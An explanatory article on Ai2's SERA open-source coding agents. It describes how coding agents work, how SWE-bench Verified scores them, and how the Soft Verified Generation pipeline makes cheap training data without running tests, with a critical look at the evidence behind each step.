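# SERA: Ai2's open-source coding agents and the cheap method used to train them

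## Coding agents and how they were trained up to 2025

SERA (Soft-Verified Efficient Repository Agents) is a family of coding agents that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 27 January 2026, along with their training data and code. A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until it submits a change. One researcher, two engineers and two advisors worked on SERA (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, *SERA*, 2026), and Ai2 (2026) credits most of the work to a single researcher.

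Ai2's main contribution with SERA was a cheaper way to make training data. Why this matters is hard to understand without knowing how a coding agent works and how other teams trained theirs in 2025.

### One issue, from report to patch

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of an agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as its model, working on a bug in requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages. A user had reported the bug on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code and discuss its faults. The user's program had passed the word GET to the library as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. When the library converted this to text, it wrongly included the `b` and the quotation marks in the word, and the request came back with "404 Not Found".

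The agent first looked for `sessions.py`, the file named in the issue, and found two copies. It opened the one that was not in a build directory. The file has 671 lines and the agent's viewer shows at most 100 at a time, so the agent searched for the faulty function call, found it on line 428 and jumped there. It inserted three lines above the call, including a comment, to decode the word to ordinary text if it arrives as bytes. Then it wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with `b'GET'`, and got back status 200, the code for success. It deleted the script and submitted its work, using ten commands in all.

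The agent never ran that script on the unrepaired code, although its instructions advised it to reproduce the bug first. The 200 alone was therefore weak evidence that the edit had fixed anything, but the project's own tests passed, which confirmed the fix. The library's developers had fixed the bug more neatly, with a conversion function already in the library.

The scaffold is the program around the model. It defines the model's tools (here the search commands, the file viewer, the editor and a command line) and passes their results back to the model. In this run the scaffold was SWE-agent, which Ai2 later used for SERA. A scaffold's design affects how many issues a model solves. On a set of 300 issues, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with SWE-agent and 11% with only a Linux command line.

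A rollout is one complete run of an agent on one task. A trajectory is the record of a rollout, with all its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The rollout ends with a patch, a line-by-line list of changes to the code. In the example, the patch adds three lines, while the trajectory fills many pages.

The model chooses each action based on the trajectory so far, which grows with every step. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) writes this history as h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t), where o_0 is the text of the issue, each a is an action and each later o is the output of the preceding action. The whole history has to fit into the model's context length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can take in at once. Trajectories often need 32,000 tokens or more. Ai2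 scored SERA-32B, its largest model, at context lengths of 32K and 64K tokens.

The order of work in the example is typical. Tim Dettmers (2026), who began Ai2's work on coding agents, studied trajectories from the leading commercial models and found the same workflow in all of them. The model reads the issue and traces the related functions through the codebase. It writes a fix and a script that reproduces the bug, in either order, then keeps editing until the script no longer fails and submits the result.

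### How SWE-bench Verified works

The requests issue comes from SWE-bench, the benchmark behind nearly every score in this field up to 2025. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 Python projects. They kept those that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the developers' own fix changes about 33 of them, so much of the difficulty is in finding where to make the change.

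An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. After the agent submits a patch, the evaluator applies it and runs two groups of tests. Those that failed before the developers' fix must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. If any of these tests fails, the issue counts as unresolved. The resolve rate is the share of issues the agent resolves.

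Some of the original tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the hidden test required a warning with exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified.

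Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Shen and colleagues count 231 from the web framework Django, 75 from the algebra library Sympy and 44 from the documentation tool Sphinx. Nearly half of a score on the benchmark therefore depends on Django tasks. OpenAI also warned that models' training data probably included these public projects, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

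Scores nevertheless rose quickly. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full benchmark. It had no agent loop and wrote each patch in one pass, using files that a search program had selected. A year later, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47%. By spring 2025, SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 58.2% of the Verified subset.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

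Claude and GPT-4 are closed models, which outsiders use by sending text to the owner's servers and getting text back. An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, comes with its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone with the hardware can run it and train it further. Shen and colleagues call a model fully open-source if it also comes with its training data and code, which let others repeat the work and change it.

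The label "fully open" applies only to the training that turned a general model into a coding agent. SERA-32B is Qwen3-32B with further training, and Alibaba has not published the data used to train Qwen3-32B.

In early 2025, open-weight models of this size performed poorly as coding agents. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, resolved about 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Research teams had two main ways to improve such a model.

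### Learning from a teacher

One training method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a smaller model (the student) is trained on the trajectories of a stronger model (the teacher). At each step of a trajectory, the student receives the history h_t, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's next action a_t more probable. The trajectories are recorded beforehand, so the student does not execute any actions during training.

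The difficulty is to get enough tasks for the teacher to solve. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, a paper with the same first author as the SWE-agent paper, manufactured them from working code:

1. An agent installs a project and runs its tests. A person checks the result, and the project stays in if more than 80% of its tests pass.
2. A language model or a simple program puts a bug into the code, for example by rewriting a function, deleting a condition or undoing an old fix.
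3. The pipeline runs the tests and keeps the bug only if it breaks at least one test that passed before. About half the candidates survive.
4. A language model writes a GitHub-style issue from the bug, a broken test and the test output.
5. The teacher tries to resolve the issue. The tests run again, and only a successful trajectory becomes training data.

This gave 50,137 tasks from 128 projects. The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made 17,906 attempts on some of them and succeeded in 36%. The team kept at most three successful attempts per task, because too many easy repeats made the student model worse, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the remaining 5,016. The trained model resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a record for open-weight models at the time.

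The student model still scored 18 points below its teacher and got stuck more often. More than a quarter of its trajectories contained a run of at least ten repeated actions, compared with under 4% of Claude's. This approach remains limited because a student seldom does much better than the model it imitates.

SWE-smith required modest resources by the standards of the time. One author did about 20 hours of manual work, and the environments took up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimated that the original SWE-bench procedure would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes for the same number of tasks. The teacher model ran on Anthropic's servers, so the team needed its own GPUs only for the student model. But every project had to install cleanly and have a good test suite.

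### Learning from its own rollouts

The other way was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and learns from the outcome. In the setup of Golubev and colleagues, at Nebius AI, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its patch passes the tests and 0 if not, less a penalty for running too long. The model makes ten rollouts of each task, and each reward R becomes an advantage,

A = (R − m) / s,

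where m is the average reward of the ten and s their standard deviation. Suppose three of the ten pass. Then m is 0.3 and s about 0.46, so a successful rollout has an advantage of +1.53 and a failed one −0.65. Training makes the actions in the successful trajectories more probable and those in the failed ones less so. If all ten earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing.

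This route needs no teacher, so it isn't limited by a teacher's ability. However, a weak model fails almost every task, which leaves it little to learn from. Golubev and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-72B, which resolved 11% of tasks and often formatted its commands incorrectly. They first fine-tuned it on 6,548 of its own successful trajectories, which raised the rate to about 20%, and then used reinforcement learning, which raised it to 39%.

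The greater difficulty is the computing infrastructure. Each rollout needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project where the agent can run commands and the tests can run afterwards, and training requires new rollouts throughout. For *DeepSWE* (2025), Together AI and the Agentica team trained an agent on 4,500 tasks, which took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each round started 512 sandboxes at once, eight for each of 64 tasks. With other experiments running at the same time, there were thousands of sandboxes, which crashed the software that managed them. The team had to spread the load over a cluster of machines, each with about 200 processor cores and 6 terabytes of disk.

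Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SkyRL-Agent* that GPUs sat idle while CPUs set up sandboxes and ran tests. They overlapped the CPU and GPU work, which kept the GPUs about 90% busy and made rollout generation 1.55 times as fast.

| Agent | Route | Base model | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Teacher | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.8% | 40.2% | Yang and colleagues |
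| DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 23% | 42.2% | Together AI |
| SA-SWE-32B | Reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 24.4% | 39.4% | Cao and colleagues |
| Nebius agent | Own successes, then reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-72B | 11.4% | 39.0% | Golubev and colleagues |

All four agents scored near 40% on SWE-bench Verified. The teams used different scaffolds and context lengths, so a gap of two or three points between them means little. In February 2026, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reported a much higher score, 64.0%, for an agent with a base model of about 30 billion parameters.

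Shen and colleagues cite team size as evidence that reinforcement learning is complex, putting the average at 12 or more authors. This evidence is weak, because the three papers whose authors they count have 9, 15 and 9, an average of 11, and SWE-smith, which used no reinforcement learning, has 10. The hardware used for reinforcement learning is better evidence of its complexity.

### Why tests seemed indispensable

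Both routes relied on unit tests, small programs that developers use to check that their code behaves as intended. In reinforcement learning, the tests supplied the reward. In SWE-smith, they confirmed that an injected bug broke the code and that the teacher had repaired it. Nearly two thirds of the teacher's attempts failed the second check and were kept out of the training data. Yang and colleagues argued that data without runnable tests offers no reliable way to validate a solution, and leaves a model to learn from the surface form of code or from rewards for superficial similarity to a known answer.

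One score in their own results table fits this view badly. SWE-RL, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with such similarity rewards, scored 41.0%, slightly above their agent. It was more than twice the size and wrote its patch in one pass instead of working in a loop, so the comparison proves little either way. Still, the result was a hint that training without tests could get further than most people assumed.

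Test results can also be unreliable. Some tests pass on one run and fail on the next, and Golubev and colleagues ran theirs 50 times to remove such cases. An agent can pass by luck too. Together AI found that rewarding accidental successes could make training collapse, and stopped training on rollouts that ran out of time or steps before the agent submitted.

Infrastructure was the main obstacle for a small group. The usual way of training coding agents took hundreds of GPUs and large teams, which Dettmers compared to an industrial kitchen. Ai2's group had 32 GPUs, which he compared to "a hot plate and a frying pan", and lacked the resources to build a system for running tests.

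## Ai2's first attempts, August 2024 to late 2025

Tim Dettmers was new to coding agents when he started working on them at Ai2 in August 2024. He was known for his work on quantization, which shrinks a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits. By his own account, that research was reaching diminishing returns, and he doubted that chatbots would bring the productivity gains he wanted from AI. The switch surprised colleagues who had hoped he would help with efficient training, and he published nothing for about a year.

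Most of what is known about the group's early work comes from a blog post that Dettmers wrote for SERA's release. The post has no tables and often leaves out which model he used. Shen and colleagues report on the finished method, so Dettmers's account is almost the only support for the figures from the earlier stages.

### Repairs to an 8B model

Dettmers began with an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters, which solved essentially none of the issues in SWE-bench, while closed models solved around 30% at the time. He read trajectories to see what went wrong and found that small open-weight models were very bad at copying.

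A coding agent has to copy text all the time. To find where the code uses a function it has read about, such as `parse_header_links`, it must copy the name character for character into a search command. If it writes `parse_headers_link`, the search finds nothing. A person would probably notice the mistake, but the small models tended to write something like "This does not work. Let me try something else" and abandon a nearly correct search.

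Dettmers first added a fuzzy search, which matches a misspelled name to the most similar function in the codebase. This raised the solve rate from 0% to 7%. New rollouts showed that the model also sometimes left out the tag that marks the end of a tool call, so the scaffold found no call to run. Ensuring that the tag was always present raised the rate to 14%. Further changes of the same kind, which Dettmers does not describe, raised it to 24%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25% with the scaffolds of the time.

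The two repairs he describes changed how the scaffold handled the model's output and did not change the model's weights. The model could evidently fix some bugs already, but its clerical errors had hidden this. The gains are also too large to be noise. In their later experiments, Shen and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points between repeated runs, and the smallest of these gains is 7 points. Dettmers says he measured such variation carefully from the start, a habit from his quantization work.

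The repairs soon mattered less, because the Qwen 3 models that Alibaba released in spring 2025 mostly got their tool calls right without them. Training data became the main obstacle.

### Who did the work

By November 2024, colleagues working on scientific agents were interested in using Dettmers's methods, so he had turned to building a general agent framework. In February 2025, health problems forced him to take a break. He had already promised Ethan Shen an internship, and he mentored Shen during the break although he could not write code himself.

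Shen had led projects on vision models and language model efficiency, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Ethan Shen*, but he had never worked on coding agents. He started the day before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. For long stretches he was almost the only person on the project, and GeekWire credits him with much of the development work.

Saurabh Shah, who had built infrastructure for reinforcement learning, joined when the group was close to its final method. Danny Tormoen joined later to prepare the release, and wrote the software that connects SERA to Claude Code. The fifth author, Ali Farhadi, is Shen's PhD advisor at the University of Washington and was Ai2's chief executive until March 2026. Dettmers's post does not mention him.

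Shen and colleagues say that they started with three researchers and 32 GPUs, so Dettmers's description of five researchers with 32 GPUs overstates the size of the early team.

### Search first, editing second

Collecting training data from real GitHub issues was too much work for one newcomer, so the group decided to generate its own. The easiest way is to break working code, as SWE-smith did, and keep the original as the solution.

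Dettmers and Shen first planned to teach the job in two parts, training a model to search first and edit afterwards. An agent must find a bug before it can fix it, and has a good chance of fixing it once it does. They also hoped that search skills would carry over to other kinds of digital work. In an interview for The AI Economy's *Why Ai2’s SERA Could Change How Software Gets Written*, Shen described the idea as dividing the work among specialized models.

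SWE-bench scores only the final patch, so it has no exercises that isolate searching. The group needed a proxy task, an artificial exercise that is easy to produce in bulk and builds an ability SWE-bench requires. They judged each candidate task by running several models on it and on SWE-bench, then computing the correlation between the two sets of scores.

A proxy task looks relevant to SWE-bench if models' scores on the two are strongly correlated. For example, four models might score 5%, 15%, 24% and 35% on SWE-bench. If they score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the proxy task, in the same order, the correlation is above 0.99. If they instead score 50%, 70%, 40% and 60%, the correlation is about 0.03, and training on that task would probably be wasted.

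In the best task, a language model summarized a function, and the model in training had to find that function in the codebase from the summary alone. Anyone can make thousands of these exercises, because the answer is always the function that was summarized. Dettmers reports a correlation of almost 1 between the task and SWE-bench.

The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because stronger models do better at most things and many tasks would show a similar one. Dettmers also does not say how many models he compared. The training result is more convincing. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, 8B models searched codebases almost as well as the leading commercial models. Dettmers calls this the group's first state-of-the-art result, though he gives no score. He and Shen decided not to publish it and to wait for a better result. They reasoned that they could still publish quickly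 if another team reached the same result first.

Editing was harder to teach. The group inserted a bug into working code and described it in a GitHub-style issue. The model received the issue, the buggy code and a search record that led to the right function, so it only had to learn the repair. This gave good results, but 500 examples were far too few. Edits have to be exact and bugs come in many forms, so the model needed many examples with many different bugs.

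This removed the reason for splitting the job, because training the editing model alone took as much computing as training on whole trajectories, from the issue to the patch. When the group tried whole trajectories, the results were nearly as good and the procedure was much simpler, so they dropped the split.

Separate search models can save time. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes two that the company Cognition trained with reinforcement learning, which match the leading coding models at finding relevant code in about a tenth of the time. Cognition wanted faster responses for users, whereas Ai2's group wanted cheap training.

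### End-to-end training without tests

The new procedure, from inserting the bug to training the student model, was close to that of SWE-smith, which Yang and colleagues had released in April 2025 while the Ai2 group was working on editing. The difference was that Yang and colleagues checked their data with tests.

Ai2's group also tried to verify its data fully, but gave up. Testing required processor time and a system that someone had to build and maintain, which Dettmers judged infeasible with Shen working almost alone. Shen told The AI Economy that existing methods were "very cumbersome, hard for us to implement" and that he wanted the easiest way to generate data at scale. By both accounts, the group dropped the tests because it lacked the resources for them, before there was evidence that a model could learn well without them.

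Instead of running tests, the group compared patches, a method it called soft verification. The pipeline recorded each inserted bug, so it also had the lines that would undo it. If the teacher's patch matched at least 50% of those lines, the trajectory became training data. For a bug that altered four lines, restoring two was enough.

This check is crude. It can accept a patch that has half of the right lines but leaves the program broken, and reject a working patch that has no lines in common with the expected one. The repair to the requests library described earlier passed the project's tests, but it would probably have failed this check because the agent wrote three lines of its own where the developers used an existing function.

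The group also needed an affordable teacher model. It tried closed models first, and Shen recalls spending thousands of dollars for "a small bump in performance". He also complained that providers limit heavy users and sometimes substitute a weaker model. The group settled on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Shen and colleagues rate it about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher in SWE-smith. It runs on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or on four with a shorter context length. GLM-4.6 was stronger, but at 357 billion parameters it was too big for a cluster of 32 GPUs that also had to handle training and evaluation.

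After its first breakthrough, the group expanded to 96 GPUs. By Dettmers's figures, generating 7,000 trajectories takes 19 GPU-days. At that rate, the 140,000 trajectories the group eventually made with GLM-4.5-Air would take 12 days on 32 GPUs and four days on 96.

Dettmers believes that the shortage helped. In *The best model for your team?*, a podcast from April 2026, he recalls a long internship at Meta during his PhD, when he had hundreds of GPUs and ran many experiments. He says he made more discoveries back at his university, where he had far fewer GPUs and had to choose each experiment carefully. This is one person's recollection, and his group tripled its own hardware when it could. But the shortage explains why the group gave up tests while most others in the field relied on them.

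### Prompting for bugs that nobody had planted

The teacher needed some hint of where to look for the inserted bugs, but a precise hint would leave it nothing to search for. The group used the call graph, a map of which functions in a program call which others. They looked for chains in which function A calls B and B calls C, and told the teacher that there was a bug "downstream from A".

The group had asked for bug fixes, but the hint was so vague that the teacher often refactored code (reorganized it without changing what it does) or improved documentation instead. At first, this looked like a defect in the data.

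Shah, who joined at this point, had seen something similar in reinforcement learning, where training on incorrect data often gives good results. In the podcast, Dettmers explains this by saying that a weak model first has to learn how to turn an instruction into a series of steps in a codebase, and it can learn that from a trajectory with a faulty outcome. He adds that correct outcomes may matter more once the model is stronger. The group later tested whether unchecked data is as good as checked data.

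Developers spend much of their time on changes that fix no bug. Shen and colleagues also point out that real pull requests very often tidy code, enforce a style or adjust how something behaves. Training data that includes such changes may be closer to real work than data made up only of bug fixes.

Because so many of the trajectories had little to do with the planted bug, the group stopped planting bugs. Instead, they took an unmodified codebase, picked a function at random and told the teacher model that there was a bug downstream from it, even if the function called nothing else. Dettmers concedes that prompting a model this way is "ridiculous", since nobody has put a bug there.

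The teacher nearly always changed something anyway. It might add a check for an unusual input the developers had overlooked, correct a misleading comment or rewrite clumsy code. Occasionally it found a real bug. Each attempt needed only a function and a one-sentence instruction, so almost any codebase could supply as much data as the group had the hardware to generate.

But without a planted bug, the old check no longer worked, because there was no expected repair to compare with the teacher's patch. The group instead turned that patch into a task description, had the teacher attempt the task from the description alone, and compared the two patches.

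## Soft Verified Generation: how the training data is made

Ai2 calls this procedure Soft Verified Generation. Shen and colleagues write the trajectories of the teacher's two rollouts as T1 and T2 and the resulting patches as P1 and P2:

1. First rollout: T1, P1 = M(function, bug type, C)
2. Description: synthetic pull request = M(T1, sample pull request)
3. Second rollout: T2, P2 = M(synthetic pull request, C)
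4. Comparison: r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1|

Here M is the teacher, C is the codebase and r measures how much of the first patch reappears in the second.

In SWE-smith, a task was a bug that made a test fail. Shen and colleagues count any instruction aimed at changing the code as a task. Like Dettmers, they argue that a trajectory can teach useful skills even if its patch is wrong. Ai2 (2026) describes this as the main idea behind SERA: training data should resemble how a developer works on a problem, and the exact details of correct code matter less.

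An invented function, `parse_duration`, shows how the steps fit together. It belongs to a job-scheduling library and converts text such as "1h30m" into seconds. It works, and no user has complained about it.

### The first rollout

The pipeline picks `parse_duration` and randomly draws one of 51 bug types, which Shen and colleagues compiled from research on bugs in real Java and Python programs. If it draws "boundary conditions and edge case handling", for example, the pipeline gives the teacher a prompt with the claim that there is a bug of this type downstream of `parse_duration`.

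The real prompts are worded slightly more mildly. In Ai2's *Sera 4.5A Full T1 v3*, a set of first rollouts republished by the non-profit LAION, they begin "There appears to be an issue with" and then give the bug type and the function. Several of the types are not bugs in the ordinary sense. One prompt, for the data library Dask, concerns "code clarity and complexity management". Another, for a library that detects the language of a text, concerns "code testability and design for testing". A teacher that reorganizes code in response to such prompts is following its instructions.

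The function is only a starting point, and the teacher can change code elsewhere. One prompt named a function in chardet, a library that guesses how a text file is encoded, but the teacher's patch begins with a change to a different file. For the web framework Tornado, the pipeline picked a test of Facebook logins, and the patch begins with a change to the authentication code.

The teacher works in SWE-agent, which keeps every tool result in full in the history. Many other groups delete old results during a rollout to save space. Shen and colleagues don't, because each group's deletion rules differ slightly, which makes scores hard to compare. They also think a good agent should avoid needlessly long outputs in the first place.

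A rollout can last at most 115 steps, and few reach that limit. The trajectories in the LAION copy have between 28 and 232 messages. Two messages in each trajectory are the general instructions and the prompt, and each step adds two more, an action and a result, so the rollouts took between 13 and 115 steps.

In the example, the teacher reads `parse_duration` and tries some unusual inputs. Empty text and "hello" both give 0 seconds, and "-5m" gives −300. The teacher adds three checks of two lines each, which raise an error if the text is empty, contains no unit of time, or comes to zero seconds or less. It also adds four lines of documentation, so the first patch changes ten lines.

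The third check is a mistake because it makes the function reject "0s", which is a reasonable duration for a job that should start at once. The pipeline runs no tests, so the teacher gets no sign of the error.

After the rollout, the teacher checks whether its change fits the prompt. If it rejects the change, the pipeline discards the rollout and tries again with another bug type, for up to three attempts in total. The teacher rejects about 2% of rollouts, and fewer than 1% of functions fail all three attempts. The pipeline also removes duplicate patches, which are very rare.

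This check is much weaker than a test because the teacher grades its own work, and only for relevance. The change to `parse_duration` concerns edge cases, so it passes even though it contains a mistake.

### The description and the second rollout

The teacher now receives its complete first trajectory, including the scripts it ran, their output and the patch, and writes a description of the change. Shen and colleagues call this text a synthetic pull request. Dettmers calls it a GitHub issue, which is closer to how it reads. For `parse_duration`, it might be:

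> `parse_duration` accepts invalid input. An empty string returns 0 and "-5m" returns -300. It should raise a ValueError for empty text, a missing unit or a duration that is not positive, with the messages "empty duration", "unknown unit" and "duration must be positive" respectively.

The pipeline shows the teacher a sample from SWE-bench Verified as an example of such a description, just as SWE-smith did. Shen and colleagues stress that their training data contains no information about the benchmark's bugs or issues. The sample is part of the teacher's prompt and not of the training data, but the new descriptions copy its format. The student therefore practises on tasks that look like those in the benchmark, which may help its score. According to the instructions that Shen and colleagues published with their code, users can instead supply old issues from their own projects as samples.

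The second rollout starts from the original codebase, without the first patch. The teacher receives only the description from the first rollout. It has to find the function, work out what to change and submit its own patch. The pipeline runs the teacher at a temperature of 0.6 by default. Temperature controls how much chance affects each word a model writes, so two attempts at the same task usually differ.

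In the example, the teacher writes the same three checks because the description specifies the conditions and the error messages. It does not change the documentation, but it adds eight lines of tests. The second patch changes 14 lines, six of which are also in the first patch.

Both trajectories can become training data, and a model learns slightly different things from each. The first-rollout trajectory starts from a vague hint and shows the teacher looking for something to improve. The second starts from a specific description, as an agent does in SWE-bench, and is shorter on average.

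### Comparing the two patches

The last step computes the line-level recall, the share of the first patch's changed lines that reappear in the second. For `parse_duration`,

r = |P2 ∩ P1| / |P1| = 6 / 10 = 0.6.

With a threshold of 0.5, the second-rollout trajectory passes.

The eight extra lines don't affect r, because the formula divides only by the length of the first patch. If the second patch contained all ten original lines and 500 others, r would be 1. Dividing by the length of the second patch instead would account for the extra lines and give 6/14, or 0.43, in the example.

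Shen and colleagues call a trajectory "hard-verified" if r is 1, "soft-verified" if r is between 0 and 1, and "unverified" if r is 0. They describe hard verification as an "exact patch match" in the instructions for their code, but by their formula the second patch only has to contain the first.

The term "hard-verified" is also misleading, because it means here that the teacher made the same change twice, whereas verification in other work on coding agents usually means that a patch passed tests. If the second patch had also included the four lines of documentation, r would be 1, but `parse_duration` would still reject "0s". The description makes this mistake more likely to recur, because it turns the faulty check into a requirement that a careful teacher will follow.

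A high r therefore indicates that the description was clear and that the teacher followed it in much the same way as before. A low r is harder to interpret, because the description may have been vague, the second attempt may have failed, or the teacher may have found a different solution that works just as well.

### Three datasets from 121 codebases

Ai2 ran the pipeline on 121 Python codebases from the set of 128 that Yang and colleagues had prepared for SWE-smith. It left out seven that contain little or no Python.

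Ai2 also used the SWE-smith containers, in which Yang and colleagues had already installed each project. Soft Verified Generation runs no tests, but the teacher needs a working installation to run its scripts. Yang and colleagues had kept only projects in which most tests passed, so the general datasets all come from projects with working test suites, although the method does not require them. To add another codebase, a user has to specify how to install it, but a command for running its tests is optional. Ai2's code supports only Python.

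| Dataset | Teacher | Passes through the functions | First-rollout trajectories | Second-rollout trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sera-4.5A-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Sera-4.5A-Full | GLM-4.5-Air | up to 3 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Sera-4.6-Lite | GLM-4.6 | 1 | 36,000 | 36,000 |

The numbers are approximate. One pass covers about 300 functions per codebase on average. Each further pass draws a new bug type for every function, so the same function leads to a different task. Ai2 stopped the larger run after several days, before the third pass was complete.

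Sera-4.5A-Full includes all of Sera-4.5A-Lite, so the total is about 212,000 trajectories, not the 284,000 that the table seems to add up to. Shen and colleagues called the collection the largest open dataset for coding agents at the time. They estimate that each trajectory costs less than 20 cents, including training on it.

In principle, the method can produce far more data. Dettmers points out that a codebase with 1,000 functions gives 51,000 combinations when paired with 51 bug types. But Ai2 used at most three bug types per function for these datasets, so it is unclear how much a student model would learn from the fiftieth trajectory about the same function.

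So little checking lets some strange data through. For example, the longest patch in the LAION copy has 1.55 million characters, far more than a fix for one function would need.

### Training the student

The student is Qwen3-32B. Shen and colleagues chose it over the older Qwen 2.5 models because it makes fewer mistakes in its tool calls. They used supervised fine-tuning alone, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. To make the teacher's actions in a trajectory more probable, training reduces the loss

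L = −Σ log p(a_t | h_t),

where the sum runs over the steps, h_t is the history up to step t, and a_t is what the teacher wrote at that step, including its reasoning. Tool results are part of the history, but the student does not learn to predict them, since the scaffold will supply them when the agent is in use.

The recipe is short:

- Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 32 billion weights. Cheaper methods train only a small set of additional weights.
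- Three epochs, or passes through the training data.
- A learning rate of 1e-5 (0.00001), which sets the size of each adjustment.
- A weight decay of 0.01, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero during training.
- A maximum length of 32,768 tokens per trajectory, the context length for which Alibaba built Qwen3-32B.

Ai2 trained SERA-32B, the largest SERA model, on about 25,000 second-rollout trajectories from Sera-4.6-Lite. It set no minimum recall for them because its experiments had found no clear benefit from a stricter threshold. Ai2 therefore did not use the comparison that Soft Verified Generation is named after to choose this data.

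First-rollout trajectories seem to work nearly as well as second-rollout trajectories when used as additional training data. A student trained on 16,000 second-rollout trajectories from GLM-4.6 resolved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding about 9,000 first-rollout trajectories raised this to 49.0%, and adding the same number of second-rollout trajectories instead raised it to 49.5%. The differences between the three results are not statistically significant.

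### Trajectories that are too long

About 25% of the second-rollout trajectories with full overlap in Sera-4.5A-Lite are longer than 32K tokens, as are 23% of the trajectories in SWE-smith's data. A team can leave these trajectories out or truncate them by cutting off the steps that do not fit.

Shen and colleagues suspected that truncation does more harm when it removes more of a trajectory. They defined the truncation ratio as the share of a trajectory's steps that fit within the limit, so a trajectory with 38 of its 40 steps inside the limit has a ratio of 0.95. They sorted the first-rollout trajectories in Sera-4.5A-Lite by this ratio, divided them into groups of 3,000 and trained a copy of Qwen3-32B on each group.

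The best group had an average ratio of 0.95, so its trajectories had lost a few steps at the end. Below that, scores fell gradually. A second comparison set this kind of selection against trajectories that fit completely and against a random choice of long ones:

| 3,000 first-rollout trajectories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Fit completely within 32K tokens | 40.6% ± 0.7 |
| Truncated, with the highest ratios below 1 | 43.0% ± 1.9 |
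| Truncated, chosen at random | 37.5% ± 0.5 |

Each score is the average of three runs, followed by the standard deviation. The 5.5-point gap between the two truncated sets is statistically significant (p = 0.009), so the choice of long trajectories matters.

The advantage of slightly truncated trajectories over complete ones is less certain. The same test on that 2.4-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The best ratio also varied across the three runs, at 0.95 in two and 0.92 in the third.

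If the advantage is real, Shen and colleagues suggest two likely explanations. Longer trajectories tend to come from harder tasks, and the last steps of a trajectory mostly involve submitting the patch, so the student model loses little without them.

They also conclude that preserving the earlier steps of a trajectory is better. The experiment does not test this, because both truncated sets kept the beginning and differed in how much of the end was missing. They would have had to cut the start of some trajectories to find out which part matters more.

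For their large training runs, Shen and colleagues first used the trajectories that fit, then added longer ones from the highest ratio down to 0.88. At that ratio, a 50-step trajectory keeps 44 steps. They call this cutoff cautious and did not look for the best value.

Other teams have found ways to keep the whole trajectory. *SWE-Master* (2026) used a technique called YaRN to extend a model's context length from 32K to 80K tokens, then trained it on about 60,000 examples. This takes more memory. Shen and colleagues estimate that doubling the context length nearly doubles the memory a model needs.

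*KLong* (2026) stays within the original limit by dividing a long trajectory into overlapping pieces and putting the opening, in which the agent reads a research paper, at the start of each one. The student trains on every step, and every piece includes the background to the task. This might also suit SERA's data, with the issue text as the opening.

### The teacher's reasoning

GLM-4.5-Air writes out its reasoning before each tool call. To test whether this text matters for training, Shen and colleagues removed it from 4,200 second-rollout trajectories. A student model trained on the complete trajectories resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, while one trained without the reasoning resolved 23.0%.

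The first figure is an average of three runs, but the second comes from a single run. Repeated runs usually differ by only a point or two, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points. Before this training, Qwen3-32B scored 24.4%. Training on the tool calls alone therefore brought no improvement, even though they contained every search, edit and command the teacher had used.

GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score about the same on SWE-bench Verified, but a student trained on 4,933 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air scored 38.5%, while one trained on 4,776 from Claude scored 30.0%. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to GLM-4.5-Air's longer, more detailed reasoning. Providers of closed models often hide the full reasoning, which is another reason to choose an open-weight teacher when generating training data.

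The experiment only partly supports this explanation. It compared trajectories with reasoning to trajectories without any, so it cannot show that detailed reasoning is better than brief reasoning. Qwen3-32B normally reasons before it acts, so the score may also be low simply because training on thousands of examples without reasoning made it stop. A fairer test would shorten the reasoning in GLM-4.5-Air's trajectories and leave the tool calls unchanged.

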